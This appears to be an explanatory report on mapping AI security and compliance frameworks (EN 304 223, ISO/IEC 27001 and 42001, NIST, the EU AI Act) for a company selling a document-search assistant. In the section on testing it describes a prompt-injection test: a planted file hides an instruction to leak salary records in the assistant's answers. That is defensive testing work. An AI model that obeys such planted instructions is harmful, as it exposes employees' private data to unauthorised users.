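CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a provider runs and documents its work on high-risk AI, so a company could follow it fully and still have no presumption that its assistant can resist an attack.

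EN 304 223 has no annex linking its provisions to the Act's articles. However, ETSI contributes to the European committee's harmonised standards, as the committee's chair explains in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025). Some of the ideas in EN 304 223 could therefore gain legal effect through prEN 18282. Following EN 304 223 now would be useful preparation, but a seller should not describe it as compliance with the Act.

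The July amendments also added a route that doesn't depend on prEN 18282. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies the conditions in that law. This probably helps a company that sells installed software more than one that only offers a service through a website, because the Act mainly covers products.

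### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses the risks and the effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. It compares its controls with the 38 listed in an annex and can leave out some of those listed if it gives a reason.

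A certification body, not ISO, audits the organisation and issues the certificate. The audit usually has two stages. Auditors first check whether the documents and plans are in place, and then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

A buyer should first read the scope printed on the certificate. If it covers only the company's research team, the certificate is no evidence about the hosted assistant. Even with the right scope, a certificate shows that the company manages AI risks in an organised way, not that the assistant resists prompt injection. An auditor who finds a documented risk, a named owner and a plan for dealing with it may be satisfied even though the weakness is still there. Test results are better evidence of how well the assistant resists prompt injection.

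The certificate fits Article 15 badly for the same reason, since the article applies to the system and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation. Citing ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal would give it legal effect only for the requirements it covers.

### Choosing a main control set

It is easier for a company to choose one set of controls as a base and add whatever the other frameworks require than to run a separate project for each framework, which would repeat much of the work. The best base depends mostly on who the company's customers are.

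| Main set | Best suited to | Outside proof | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF | US businesses of any size | NIST offers no certificate | Outcomes are broad, so the company still has to choose controls |
| SP 800-53 | Suppliers to federal agencies | Federal authorisation for cloud services, through the FedRAMP programme | More than a thousand controls and enhancements |
| ISO/IEC 27001, with 42001 if needed | Companies with business customers in several countries | Certificates | Audit fees, and little detail on attacks against AI |
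| EN 304 223 | Small AI companies selling in the UK and Europe | Depends on the separate ETSI assessment document | Assumes that ordinary security is already in place |

EN 304 223 is free and has only 72 provisions, but it builds on security practices that some organisations may not have. It tells organisations to add AI to their cybersecurity training programme and to assess outside components in line with their existing software processes. A ten-person start-up may have neither the programme nor the processes, so it could begin with Cyber Essentials or the CIS Controls and then use EN 304 223 for its AI.

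The Texas company should choose ISO/IEC 27001. Three of its four markets are abroad, business customers in all four recognise the certificate, and the standard is on the Texas list. ISO/IEC 27001 also lets an organisation take controls from any source, so the company can add provisions from EN 304 223 to its list of controls and have the same auditor check them.

If the company's main customers were federal agencies, SP 800-53 would be better despite its size, since the company would have to work with those controls anyway. ISO/IEC 42001 can wait until customers ask for it. It shares its basic structure with ISO/IEC 27001, so the company could later use one internal audit and one management review for both.

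### Roles and duties

The company next has to settle its role under each text, because the same work has different names.

| Text | The company | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 and the UK Code | Developer and System Operator | Data Custodian for its documents; its staff are End-users |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Deployer |
| MIC guidelines | Provider | Not covered |
| EU and UK data protection law | Usually processor | Usually controller |
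| US federal contract | Contractor | Agency |

The AI Act applies to providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it covers those in Texas too.

An EU customer could also become the provider of a high-risk system by turning the general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants. The company would then have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give the customer access for testing. Under the July amendments, it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of sale could do this, but it wouldn't suit the company if it wants to sell the assistant for recruitment.

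The company can then sort its obligations by force.

| Text | Force for the company |
|---|---|
| Data protection law | Binding now |
| AI Act, Article 4, on staff's knowledge of AI | Binding now, but with no set level to reach |
| AI Act, Article 50, on transparency | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027, if it sells a version for a listed high-risk use |
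| GSA clause | Binding if a contract includes it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Customer demand |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST, MIC and OWASP guidance | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |

The law firm COBALT (2026) warns companies not to let the delay to the high-risk rules distract them from Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The product team can handle these requirements in the same release as AI security work, although they are not security requirements.

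Sorting the texts this way also keeps a salesperson from accidentally turning voluntary guidance into a contractual duty. A contract that commits the company to "all applicable NIST guidance" makes a large voluntary catalogue binding. The contract should instead name the document, edition and controls.

### Merging 29 requirements into eight controls

The table below lists eight controls for the assistant, with the identifiers of the closest items in each document. The selection is illustrative.

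| Company control | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | SP 800-53 | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List models, data and prompts | 5.2.1-1 | A.5.9 | CM-8 | Dated inventory |
| Limit what the assistant can open | 5.1.2-6 | A.8.3 | AC-6 | Quarterly permissions report, with risks |
| Check suppliers | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7 | A.5.19, A.5.21 | SR-6 | Review of the model firm |
| Assess threats | 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1 | Clause 6.1.2 | RA-3 | Threat model with its revision history |
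| Test before release | 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2 | A.8.29 | SA-11 | Test report and list of fixes |
| Log system and user actions | 5.4.2-1 | A.8.15 | AU-2 | Log sample and retention setting |
| Prepare for incidents | 5.2.2-5 | A.5.24 | IR-8 | Plan and report of the last exercise |
| Train staff | 5.1.1-1, 5.1.1-1.1 | A.6.3 | AT-2 | Course material and attendance record |

The company starts with 12 provisions from EN 304 223, nine items from ISO/IEC 27001 and eight controls from SP 800-53, or 29 in total. Merging them leaves eight controls, each with one main record. The training record also helps the company comply with Article 4 of the AI Act, and the permissions report addresses one of MIC's main recommendations.

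The fall from 29 to eight is only illustrative and doesn't measure the work saved. The table leaves out 37 of the 49 provisions in EN 304 223 that contain a requirement. Adding the UK Code, which has the same provisions as EN 304 223, would raise the first number to 41 without adding any work, so a consultant who advertised the resulting 80% reduction would be misleading customers.

The eight controls also have to cover requirements that appear in only one document. For example, EN 304 223 requires a risk assessment and AC-6 does not, so a quarterly report without a column for it will satisfy an American customer but not a European one.

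Each record should show its date, the version of the assistant and who approved it. When a British customer sends a questionnaire, the company can then attach the March permissions report it already gave its auditor. It may have to remove other customers' names first.

### Testing with community threat lists

None of the eight controls specifies which attacks to test. The company can choose them from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, look up details in the AI Exchange or MITRE ATLAS, and follow the procedure in J-AISI's guide. For a document-search assistant, the most relevant risks in the 2026 list are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and vector and embedding weaknesses.

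One test could cover two of them. A tester plants a file containing a hidden instruction to include salary records in every answer in a demonstration account. Someone without access to personnel files then asks the assistant about the holiday policy. The assistant passes if its search does not return the salary records, even if the model tries to follow the instruction. If the model ignores the instruction on the first attempt, that is only weak evidence that the records are protected, because a differently worded instruction might work.

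The report of this test is evidence for all three documents in the table, and it follows MIC's advice on red teaming. If the tester also discovered a violation of the Texas AI law, the report could support a defence under that law.

### Gaps, owners and new editions

The company will not meet everything at once, so it needs a list of gaps with one person responsible for each.

| Gap | Where it comes from | Owner | Next step |
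|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has assessed the risks of the assistant's permissions | EN 304 223, 5.1.2-6 | Head of security | Add risks to the quarterly report |
| The company relies on the model firm's own evaluations | EN 304 223, 5.2.3-3 | Head of engineering | Repeat the main tests on each new model |
| The model can change before users hear about it | EN 304 223, 5.2.3-4 | Product manager | Use a fixed model version and announce changes |
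| The company cannot explain how the model was trained | Questions from federal buyers | Contracts manager | Ask the model firm |
| There is no public way to report a weakness | EN 304 223, 5.2.2-4 | Head of security | Publish a disclosure policy |

The fourth gap may never close, because the model firm can refuse to answer. EN 304 223 partly allows for this. A System Operator may use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk, adds safeguards and shares the justification with End-users. A federal agency might not accept that, in which case the company may have to choose another model or give up the contract.

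The company should review the list once a year and whenever one of its documents changes. Texas sets a useful deadline, under which a company keeps its protection if it updates its programme within a year of a new edition, or by the edition's implementation date if that is later. If ISO published a new ISO/IEC 27001 on 1 March 2027 with no implementation date, the company would have until 1 March 2028. It should move faster for OWASP's list, since a new ranking may include attacks that the tests have never covered.

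### What several frameworks cost

Reliable figures on the cost of following several AI security frameworks are scarce. DSIT obtained very few when it consulted on the UK Code. The EU called the AI Act's compliance burden "heavier than expected" in its July 2026 amendments, but gave no amount.

Older evidence from ordinary cybersecurity suggests that duplication is a problem even when frameworks have a common source. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States*, compared the rules that four federal agencies set for states receiving their data. Federal agencies are supposed to base such rules on NIST's guidance, but between 49% and 79% of the requirements had conflicting values, such as different limits on failed logins before an account locks.

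The Texas company will have the same problem with contracts. If one customer wants notice of a breach within 72 hours and another within 24, the company can promise everyone 24. But if one customer requires it to keep logs for a year and another requires it to delete them after a month, the company would need separate settings for each, and the merged control would save less than it appears to in the table.

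The EU has tried to reduce the burden on smaller companies. Under the July amendments, small and medium-sized providers of high-risk AI can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which the bodies that assess them must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. These measures don't lower the required level of security, and they won't help with questionnaires from customers.

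A more serious objection is that compliance takes time away from security work. A 200-person company may have only three or four people working on security, and they can't fix the search filter while they are collecting screenshots for an auditor. The frameworks can also lead them to prioritise the wrong work. A team short of time could keep logs, never analyse them and still conform to EN 304 223.

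The usual reply is that customers will ask for proof anyway, and that an outside requirement can get money for work that managers would otherwise postpone. A certificate deadline may be the only reason the company tests its incident plan this year. Merging also reduces the work of providing proof. As an invented example, suppose each of the 29 items took three hours of evidence-gathering a year, and each of the eight merged records took five because it had to satisfy more readers. The total would fall from 87 hours to 40. The saving is in paperwork, where the objection is strongest.

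The reply is convincing for evidence that the security team produces during its work, such as test reports and permission reviews. It is much weaker for documents that only an auditor will read. The company should therefore cut those documents first and keep a few recommendations that no auditor will insist on, starting with reading the logs. If it can't afford both, it should pay someone to read the logs every week rather than pay for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
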